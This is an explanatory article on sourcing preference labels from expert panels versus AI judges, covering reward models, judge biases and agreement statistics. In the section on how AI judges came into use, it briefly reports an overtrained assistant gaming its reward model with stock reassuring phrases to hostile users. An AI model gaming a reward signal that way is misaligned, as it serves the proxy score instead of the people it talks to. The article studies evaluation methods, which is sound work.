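# Choosing between human experts and AI judges as sources of preference labels

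## Preference labels that cannot be checked against an answer key

A preference label records that a person or a model judged one of two outputs to be better than the other. Developers use these labels to train language models and to find out which model does a task best. For some tasks, such as writing a program that runs or adding up numbers, they can check the labels against an answer key (also called ground truth), a set of labels known to be correct by some means other than the judgement under test. Much expert work has no answer key. To label a pair of treatment plans or legal memos, for example, someone has to read both and choose the better one. Developers can give this job to an expert panel, which is several people with specialist knowledge who label the same kind of items, or to an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or score outputs in a person's place.

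A paediatrician in 2001 might have asked when a baby with severe eczema can first eat peanut. Answer A is to wait until the third birthday, with no mention that the question is unsettled. Answer B is to start within the first year, with a note that no trial has yet tested either option. A labeller reads both and picks A. The label consists of the question, the two answers and the letter A. It does not record the labeller's reasons, how close the choice was, or whether a colleague would have picked B.

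Some labelling forms record a separate preference for each of several criteria. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had sent to a clinical AI tool. The physicians rated accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness separately, each on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". In one pair, about yearly laboratory tests after bariatric surgery, one answer explained at some length why lifelong monitoring matters. The other was mostly a checklist, with extra tests such as vitamin A and selenium tied to particular operations or symptoms. A physician could easily find the checklist more complete and the explanation more useful, and a form with only one overall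 rating would not record that difference.

### What the labels are for

In training, the labels usually pass through a reward model, which learns from them to give any output a score. Those scores then steer the training of another model. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

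$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. With $r_A = 1.2$ and $r_B = 0.4$, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 0.69. If the label is A, the penalty is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. If the label is B, the penalty is $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores together. A label can also be a fraction. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on AI labels such as "0.6 for the first, 0.4 for the second". For that label, the penalty is lowest at a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, so training would roughly halve the difference in the example.

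The formula also shows that consistent bias does more damage than random error. If A is the better output and labellers choose the wrong one at random one time in five, the fitted difference settles near $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39, and A still ranks higher. But if labellers consistently favour the longer text, the reward model learns to score length, and more labels from the same source reinforce the error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, describes AI labelling as replacing the human comparison probability with a proxy. On that account, the key questions are how well the proxy matches human judgement and how its bias affects later learning.

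In evaluation, developers count the labels instead of fitting scores to them. The win rate of one system against another is the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred it. If labellers can declare ties, a system can win less than half of the comparisons and still win more often than it loses. On accuracy, the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and declared ties in the other 40% or so. The win difference, which is wins minus losses, is about 30 points. Lee and colleagues made their evaluators rank outputs without ties, so a 50% win rate in their results means an even match.

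### Setting up an AI judge

An AI judge needs a prompt with the question, the two outputs, the criteria and the permitted verdicts. Feng and colleagues told each judge to act as an expert US physician, listed the same five criteria the human physicians had, and asked for one of five verdicts on each criterion in a machine-readable format. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) told their judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a single verdict of A, B or a tie. They left the model to decide how to weigh depth against accuracy. Developers can also have a judge score each output alone, say from 1 to 10, and compare the scores afterwards. This takes fewer judgments when there are many systems but can miss small differences.

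Showing each pair once is risky because a judge may change its verdict when the outputs swap places, which researchers call position bias. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4, the most consistent of their three judges, gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They therefore asked twice and declared a win only if the same answer won in both orders, counting anything else as a tie. Lee and colleagues also asked twice, but averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Zheng and colleagues' rule makes that a tie, while averaging makes it a weak label of 0.55 for A. Feng and colleagues instead placed the answers in random order, which requires only one judgment per pair. Over many pairs, the bias then cancels out of the win rates,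 though order may still determine any single label.

Instructions about ties also matter. Feng and colleagues told their judges to use the full scale and to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers". A judge told this will probably call fewer ties than a busy physician does. Feng and colleagues found that the judges reported more extreme margins than the physicians and described the judges as overconfident, but the instruction may explain some of the difference.

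The AI judge can be a single model or a jury of several models that vote or have their scores averaged. A jury reduces the effect of any one model's biases, including a tendency to favour its own outputs, but it cannot remove a mistake that all its members make. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn that judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. They compared five AI judges of a dental hygiene coach before any expert had graded the coach's answers.

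### What a "correct" label could mean

In the peanut case, saying the labeller was right to pick A could mean at least three things: that most experts in a named group would pick A, that A has more merit than the other output, or that A will turn out better later.

By the standard of expert opinion, A was very likely correct. The American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended in 2000 that parents wait until a child was three before introducing peanut, and a panel of paediatricians in 2001 would presumably have followed it. Under this standard the panel as a whole is right by definition, and a single member or an AI judge is wrong when it differs from the panel. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adopts this standard for tasks with no answer key, where "human judgment defines the correct label". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also counts human votes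 as the truth, and calculates a judge's error rates from how often it departs from them. This convention is sensible when the goal is the experts' approval, for example when a law firm needs memos that its own partners would sign.

Merit, by contrast, is how accurate and well reasoned an output is, given what anyone could have known at the time. Chan, Abrams and colleagues (2018) report in *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* that the advice to wait rested on expert opinion, not prospective trials. Answer A presented that advice as settled, while Answer B acknowledged the lack of evidence. On that point Answer B was better, however a panel would have voted. Someone could reasonably reply that departing from official guidance without a trial is a fault, but that would be an argument about the answers, which counting votes would not settle.

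Judged by later outcomes, B was correct, but it took until the mid-2010s, well over a decade after the question, to find out. The LEAP trial randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants, those with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, either to eat peanut regularly from between 4 and 11 months of age or to avoid it until they were five. *Complementary Feeding*, a review of infant diets, reports that at five, 17.2% of the children who had avoided peanut were allergic to it, against 3.2% of those who had eaten it. *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware* recounts that by 2008 observational studies had raised doubts about waiting, and new guidelines in January 2017 recommended early peanut for such infants. The labeller would have learned very little from following a single child, since about 83 in 100 of the avoiders had no peanut allergy at five.

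The answer with more merit can also lead to a worse outcome. If answer B had backed its advice with an invented trial, it would have been the worse answer on accuracy, but parents who followed it would still have done better. If the standard is merit or outcome, the panel, the AI judge or both can be wrong, and a disagreement between them doesn't alone show which one made the mistake.

Competent experts' preference for one group of research proposals over another can disappear once the work is done. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out one idea for language-processing research, written either by an expert or by an AI system. Beforehand, expert reviewers had rated the AI ideas' expected effectiveness at 6.00 out of 10 on average, against 4.83 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI ideas averaged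 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. With each idea counted once, the AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant, but the final gap between the two groups is not. The later scores were still reviewers' judgments, though made with the results in front of them, so this is not a pure test against outcomes.

### How AI judges came into use

Learning from comparisons began with human labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which dates to a 2017 paper by Christiano and co-workers, people compare pairs of outputs. A reward model learns from their choices and is then used to train the system. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

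In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model to produce some of the preference labels. They showed it a conversation, two possible replies and one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random, and asked which reply was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The team produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness this way and kept 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the reward model learned from both sources. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm. With too much training, however, the assistant began telling people who had sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", evidently because the reward model gave such phrases high scores.

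Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels directly a year later. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, and summaries from a model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The study used Reddit posts and general conversation, which need no specialist to read. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers have since extended the use of AI judges to evaluating models and to scoring outputs against rubrics in fields without checkable answers.

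### The 80% figure and specialist work

The best-known evidence for AI judges comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. On the opening questions of their test set, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This finding did a lot to make AI judges normal practice.

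The 85% agreement rate is much weaker evidence about specialist work than it seems. It excludes ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which together made up over a third of the votes. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people, and 63% between people. Many of the choices were also easy, because the six models compared ranged from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so the 70% figure is more relevant to anyone choosing between two good systems. The 58 "expert-level" labellers were mostly graduate students answering general questions. When they were shown GPT-4's reasoning after a disagreement, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. That reasoning may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may just have been fluent, and an agreement rate can't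 show which.

GPT-4 agreed with specialists less often than they agreed with each other. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers in their own fields. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, or 68% and 64% when told to act as an expert. The dietitians agreed among themselves 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. The specialists objected to harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 tended to mistake more detail for greater clarity.

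That study was small, with 25 questions per field, and its judge is now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the mid-2026 models that Feng and colleagues tested still differed from physicians. They mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the rest considerably differently. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends that developers validate a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A judge validated for completeness, for example, would still need to be validated for accuracy.

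## Collecting comparison labels from an expert panel

A developer collecting comparison labels from experts first has to decide whom to recruit, how many of them should see each item and what to ask of them. Two studies from 2026 describe these choices in enough detail to show how much the choices change the labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers judge research proposals. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 attorneys judge legal work such as client emails and analyses of court filings. In both studies a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the items.

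### Who counts as an expert

If expert approval makes a label correct, the panel should consist of the people whose approval the developer wants. Those people are often too busy, so less senior people stand in for them. Baig and colleagues wanted to know which proposals a mentor in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, would choose for the next fellows. Their ten raters had six months to four years of experience and came from MATS, another research fellowship, and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Under the scoring guide, they had to grade as though they were mentors, so a rater six months into the field had to guess what more senior people would prefer. Those guesses may well be good, but the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues had an easier job because they compared answers meant for doctors like themselves.

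Yang and colleagues recruited 51 attorneys with between 3 and 35 years of experience and a median of ten. Eleven worked at two large US firms and volunteered their time, and the other forty came through a data-labelling company. Attorneys could skip any task outside their field. They skipped one task, a summary of a credit agreement for a securities filing, 22% of the time. An option to skip is easy to offer and keeps out labels from people who would otherwise guess.

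"AI safety researcher" and "attorney" are also broad categories. The raters in the TASTE study sometimes scored proposals from areas they did not work in, and they often disagreed because they had different expectations of how a technique would behave. Baig and colleagues therefore recommend that future panels match items to raters' narrower specialties. That would probably improve the labels, though people who have spent years on a technique may overrate proposals that use it.

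### How many people should see each item

If one expert labels each item, a developer gets the most items for the money but cannot tell whether a second expert would have agreed. At least part of the set therefore needs independent labels from two or more experts. The rate at which experts agree with each other on these items is the human reference level, which the developer will later compare with an AI judge's agreement rate.

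Baig and colleagues assigned four researchers to each of 45 research questions, with three proposals per question. Each researcher read the three proposals side by side, scored each from 1 to 5 and marked their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs for discussion. Neither pair heard the other's conversation, so each could serve as a check on the other.

Yang and colleagues collected far fewer labels per pair. They generated 50 versions of each piece of legal work at each level of quality, so that no result would depend on one unusually good or bad draft. As a result, more than one attorney judged the same pair of outputs only three times in the whole study. An attorney sided with the majority of colleagues 66.2% of the time on the same task and the same contrast in quality, but the team cannot tell how often two attorneys agree about the same two memos.

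More raters per item also make the majority verdict more reliable. If each of $n$ raters (an odd number) independently picks the better output with probability $p$, the majority picks it with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater is right with probability $p = 0.67$, the majority is right about 75% of the time with three raters, 80% with five and 88% with eleven. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. Enlarging the panel does not remove a bias that its members share, and the same is true of a jury of AI judges.

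Suppose the budget covers 300 labels. Collecting one label for each of 300 items may be better for training a reward model, because random errors largely cancel out across items. Collecting three labels for each of 100 items would be more useful for testing an AI judge, because they also provide a human reference level.

### Comparing pairs or scoring against a rubric

A panel can compare two outputs directly, or score each one against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Researchers have rarely been able to test which method works better, because they would need to know already which output is better. Yang and colleagues solved this by setting the intended order of quality when they created the outputs. For each of 30 legal tasks, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning,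 willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A good judging method should rank the three levels in the intended order.

An attorney with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of producing differences in quality, including smaller models and less thinking time. The attorney found that the instructed quality levels resembled the variation one might see in junior lawyers' work. In a second check, GPT-5.4 picked the intended winner in 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good outputs and 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. It picked the intended winner up to 90% of the time with some of the other approaches, but the team wanted pairs hard enough to reveal a difference between the two methods.

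The attorneys alternated between the two methods, using only one on each task. Under the rubric method, they scored three outputs against a checklist that legal experts had written for that task, deducting points for faults such as invented material. Under the comparison method, they saw the same kinds of outputs in three pairs and chose a winner from each pair, without ties.

Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments for each task and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one, using Spearman's rank correlation. For three levels without ties this is

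$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum d^2$$

where $d$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. A task gets 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and −1 if the order comes out backwards. The average over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A value of 0.908 is roughly what one would see if about 25 tasks came out perfectly and the rest had one swap. Random orders would average zero, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

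In single judgments, an attorney comparing two outputs chose the intended winner only 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The 0.908 figure comes from pooling 11 to 23 judgments per contrast, which works like the majority vote above. A developer who plans to use one attorney per pair should therefore expect a result closer to 67% than to 0.908.

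The rubrics seem to have failed because their criteria rarely distinguished between levels of quality. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different quality on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if a checklist awards a point for mentioning each remaining claim in a lawsuit, an excellent analysis and an intermediate one will usually both earn it. The team acknowledges that better rubrics might have done better.

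All eight AI models that the team tested also recovered the intended order better by comparison than by rubric. The rates were 59.9% by comparison and 42.7% by rubric for GPT-5.4, and 89.0% and 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. When using rubrics, GPT-5.4 gave better outputs more points but also deducted more from them, an average of 3.0 for excellent outputs against 1.9 for intermediate ones, which cancelled the gain. GPT-5.4's ranking was also closer to the attorneys' under comparison (a rank correlation of 0.375) than under rubrics (0.200).

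Length is a serious complication. The intended winner was also the longer document in 99.3% of the attorneys' comparisons. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had twelve of the attorneys judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after a model had rewritten the weaker output in each pair to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The team separates the two influences with a simple model. Let $L$ be the percentage points that come with being longer and $Q$ the points that come from everything else:

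$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. For outputs of equal length, the model predicts a 57% win rate. That is not far above the 54.2% that attorneys reached with rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments. Much of the advantage of comparisons in this study may come from picking the longer document. But longer legal work is often better because it covers more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker outputs as well as lengthening them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

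Attorneys with three years of experience or less picked the intended winner in 74.6% of comparisons, while those with twenty years or more picked it in only 55.7%. The first group had just three people, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, one explanation is that senior lawyers are less impressed by length, in which case their "errors" may be better labels than the intended ones.

Comparisons still look like the better default when the question is which output is better. They took a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of outputs, so the time saving disappears when a task has many outputs, unless the developer compares only a sample of the pairs. Five outputs make ten pairs, which take about 19 minutes to compare, against 24 minutes to score the outputs. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, which take about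 86 minutes, against 47 for scoring. Rubrics also record why an output lost points, which a developer needs to know to fix a system.

Scores also make it possible to compare items that nobody read together. In the final TASTE set, 74 of the 92 pairs combine proposals written for different research questions, and the label comes from a researcher's separate scores for the two. *A Dataset of Rated Conceptual Arguments* (Emery Cooper et al., 2026) also uses expert scores, for arguments that have no accessible ground truth. Scores carry an extra source of error, since two people who think an item is equally good may give it different scores, such as a 3 and a 4.

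### Letting the experts discuss

Experts who talk to each other can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also defer to whoever is most senior or most sure. Structured discussion methods are meant to allow the correction without the deference. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, the experts never meet. They answer questions separately, receive anonymous feedback from the rest of the group, and answer again over several rounds, so they don't know whose opinion they are disagreeing with.

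The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), described in a 2018 practical guide by Victoria Hemming and co-workers, allows experts to talk to each other. Each expert first makes a private estimate, then sees and discusses the others' estimates, and then makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, often by averaging them. The first estimate records what each expert thought before anyone influenced them, and because the second is also private, experts can keep disagreeing without a confrontation. Joaquín Navajas and co-workers reported in the same year that combining the results of a few small debates can be more accurate than averaging the estimates of a large crowd. This suggests holding several separate conversations instead of one big meeting.

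Baig and colleagues followed IDEA fairly closely, except that they did not average at the end. Researchers spent 90 minutes alone on a group of five questions, which is fifteen proposals, and then 60 minutes discussing their disagreements with a partner. Afterwards each revised their own scores. The team then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

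| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement from 53% to 68% compares all labels before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among strongly confident labels, but fell slightly across all labels. One possible reason for the fall is that an hour of discussion brings two people's views closer together but moves them further from those of other pairs. The differences are also small for the amount of data. The 68% is based on about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way.

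Two details favour discussion. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% without averaging, which suggests that agreement didn't rise only because two opinions are better than one. All seven researchers who gave strongly confident labels after discussion also agreed with outsiders more on those labels than on their solo ones. However, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 labels, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The largest rise, 40 points, is based on seven labels. Discussion probably helps when people come out of it confident, but the evidence, though promising, comes from a small study.

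The recorded conversations are perhaps more useful than the percentages, because they show why experts disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a model, Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
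| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and missing knowledge of earlier work add up to 32%, and a conversation can often clear these up. Different expectations and weights make up another 44%, but a conversation may only reveal these differences. In one case, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step that someone ought to take, while the other thought it lacked novelty. After talking, they understood each other but kept nearly the same rankings. A label of "A" or "B" doesn't show this kind of disagreement, so the notes are worth keeping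 alongside it.

Without discussion or confidence ratings, a panel's results can be nearly meaningless. In a separate round, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with model-written ones. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. The team concluded that the even result was mostly noise, rather than evidence that the proposals were equally good.

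### Which labels to keep

Baig and colleagues discarded most of their data. They kept a pair only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label, even if other researchers disagreed. The team used the other researchers' scores only afterwards, as a check.

For proposals written for the same question, the two-point rule raised agreement among strongly confident labels from 68% to 83%, but cut the usable preferences from 58 to 18. Gaps that wide were rare because 72% of scores were a 2 or a 3. To get more pairs, the team matched proposals across different questions, which brought the total to 166. Four proposals then appeared between 21 and 40 times each, so the team limited every proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

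For many of these pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals. The team therefore drew one score at random for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without tied scores. Baig and colleagues also give a stricter count, which uses only pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. That count gives 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

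The 77% agreement depends on which pairs were dropped to meet the limit of ten appearances. Dropping pairs at random instead gives anything from 70% to 82%. Removing every pair that contains any of the four most common proposals leaves 52 pairs and agreement of about 70%. The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, while four supplied none. A model that does well on TASTE is therefore largely predicting those two people's preferences, which the others share most of the time.

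Filtering by confidence and score gap removes noise, because people who are guessing rarely report both strong confidence and a two-point gap, but it also removes hard cases. The panel could have produced 540 judgments of two proposals for the same question (45 questions, three pairs each, four raters), and only 18 such pairs are in the final set. The missing ones include careless labels and every pair where the proposals were about equally good. Someone choosing from a shortlist mostly faces pairs that close in quality.

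Suppose that 10% of the pairs a developer cares about are clear and 90% are close, and that an AI judge agrees with experts on 90% of the clear pairs and half of the close ones. The judge would score 90% on a test filtered to include only clear pairs, but it would agree with experts only 54% of the time in actual use. In the chat comparisons described earlier, GPT-4 also agreed with people far more often on lopsided pairs.

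Strict filtering makes more sense for a benchmark, where a wrong label penalises a judge for being right, than for training. A reward model trained only on clear pairs gets no examples of outputs that experts consider equal, and will tend to exaggerate small differences. It is safer to store every label with its confidence and score gap, and to filter separately for each use. A developer can then report how a judge does on the discarded pairs, which would show whether its good results are limited to easy pairs.

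### How AI judges did on the TASTE labels

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Each model saw the researchers' scoring guide and estimated the probability that one proposal would beat the other. The team showed every pair in both orders, with and without the research question, and averaged the results. Fable 5 did best, matching the label 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Most others were close to 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%.

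With so few pairs, most of these differences mean very little. For a judge that picks at random, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.102$$

or about ten percentage points. Random guessing would therefore land between 40% and 60% in most tests, and Fable 5 is right at the upper edge. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be a 38% chance ($1 - 0.975^{19}$) that at least one of them reached that edge by luck. They all judged the same pairs, so this figure is rough. The 92 pairs also share 50 proposals, which makes the true margin wider than ten points.

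The evidence that Fable 5 does worse than the researchers is stronger, since its margin of error runs from about 50% to 70% and the researchers' estimate is 77%. But on the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap that could easily be noise with so few pairs. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

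Position bias was one identifiable cause of the models' errors. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average, and models with larger changes tended to be less accurate, even after the team averaged over both orders. Fable 5's probabilities changed by about four points, no more than when it answered the same question twice in the same order.

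The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question. The scoring guide told both the researchers and the models that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the idea itself. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the pairs from different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. If a criterion should not count, it is better to remove the text that prompts an AI judge to use it than to tell the judge to ignore it.

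Another difference was that the models could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight. When the team separately asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the models' answers correlated moderately with the researchers' labels (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the same models' preferences. Those preferences followed what the models considered important, and these judgments of importance were only weakly related to the researchers' labels.

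Changes to the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. In the main test, the team asked each model to predict what a particular researcher had decided. When the team asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations show that they used the examples to work out which techniques a given researcher liked, which is a poor substitute for judging the proposal. Given the margin of error, some of these changes are probably due to chance, so it would be a mistake to choose a prompt based on them.

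General ability evidently isn't enough for this task. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks, which test how well a model carries out tasks on its own. In the main test on TASTE, the two models scored near chance, at 51% and 48%.

The comparison was arguably unfair to both sides. The researchers spent about six minutes per proposal alone and four in discussion, and someone deciding how two fellows should spend four months would presumably take longer and look up earlier work. The models judged from the text in the prompt, without discussion, while the researchers' 77% comes from labels and scores they had revised after talking to a partner. On their first, unfiltered labels, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The result therefore does not compare a lone expert at 77% with a model at 60%.

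The objection is fair, but more time would mainly help with misreadings and unfamiliar earlier work. It would help much less with the 44% of disagreements that came from different expectations and priorities. Experts under real conditions are often in a hurry too. In December 2025, the team entered two model-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues see the second result partly as evidence that models can write good proposals and partly as a limit of quick human review. A developer can test how much haste contributes to disagreement on their own items by running a small pilot that gives some experts ten minutes per item and others an hour, then checking whether the slower group agrees more.

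## Testing whether an AI judge can replace a panel member

Once several experts have labelled the same items, a developer can have an AI judge label them too and count how often it agrees with the experts. This count is easy to misread because experts also make mistakes, and a judge that correctly labels an item an expert got wrong is counted as disagreeing with that expert.

### Reading an agreement rate

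Take a two-way choice in which one output really is better. An expert picks it with probability $p$, the judge picks it with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A judge's agreement rate with an expert means little until the developer compares it with the rate at which experts agree with each other. Two experts who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of pairs, so in this example a judge with 75% agreement does about as well as a second expert, even though its rate is far below 100%. A judge that is always right would agree with either expert on 85% of pairs, and one that is right 70% of the time would agree on 64%.

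Raising a judge's accuracy from 70% to 100% also raises its agreement rate by only 21 points. On 100 items, an agreement rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, which corresponds to about 12 points of accuracy. A test this small can rule out a bad judge, but it will often fail to distinguish a good judge from a very good one.

An agreement rate also doesn't show which rater is better. One rater who is right 99% of the time and another who is right 75% of the time would agree on 74.5% of pairs, the same rate as the two experts above. You need at least a third rater to tell these cases apart.

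The formula fails when the judge's errors overlap with the expert's. For example, a judge could be right on 70% of pairs and repeat all of the expert's mistakes while adding some of its own. If both are right on 70% of pairs and both are wrong on 15%, they agree on 85%, the same rate as for the perfect judge.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also depends on how often the raters use each label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

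$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives two invented sets of 100 pairs.

| | Balanced labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 40 | 80 |
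| Expert prefers A, judge prefers B | 10 | 10 |
| Expert prefers B, judge prefers A | 10 | 10 |
| Both prefer B | 40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the balanced set, each rater picks A half the time, so chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$ and kappa is $0.30/0.50$. In the lopsided set, each picks A 90% of the time, so chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is slightly negative. The two raters in the lopsided set agree on 80% of items but never on a B. A judge that always answered A would agree with either rater 90% of the time.

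Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were paired at random. For the balanced set, $D_o$ is 0.20 and $D_e$ is just over 0.50, which gives an alpha of 0.60 again. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha and kappa are nearly the same. Alpha is more useful for expert panels because it allows any number of raters and missing labels. It can also count "A is better" against "A is much better" as a smaller disagreement than "A is better" against "B is better".

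Labels can be lopsided simply because of how a dataset is loaded. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on three public benchmarks. One of them, RewardBench, consists of pairs with a known preferred output, and the standard loading script always puts that output in position A. Kappa is then exactly 0 for every judge, however good, because the raw agreement rate and the rate expected by chance both equal the share of times the judge picks A. After the team randomised the positions, the same judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

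Developers should therefore randomise the order of outputs before they calculate kappa. With random order and no ties, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw rate minus one. The two experts who agree on 74.5% of pairs have a kappa of 0.49, and the perfect judge has a kappa of 0.70 with either of them. In this case kappa only changes the scale, so the comparison with the human reference level gives the same result.

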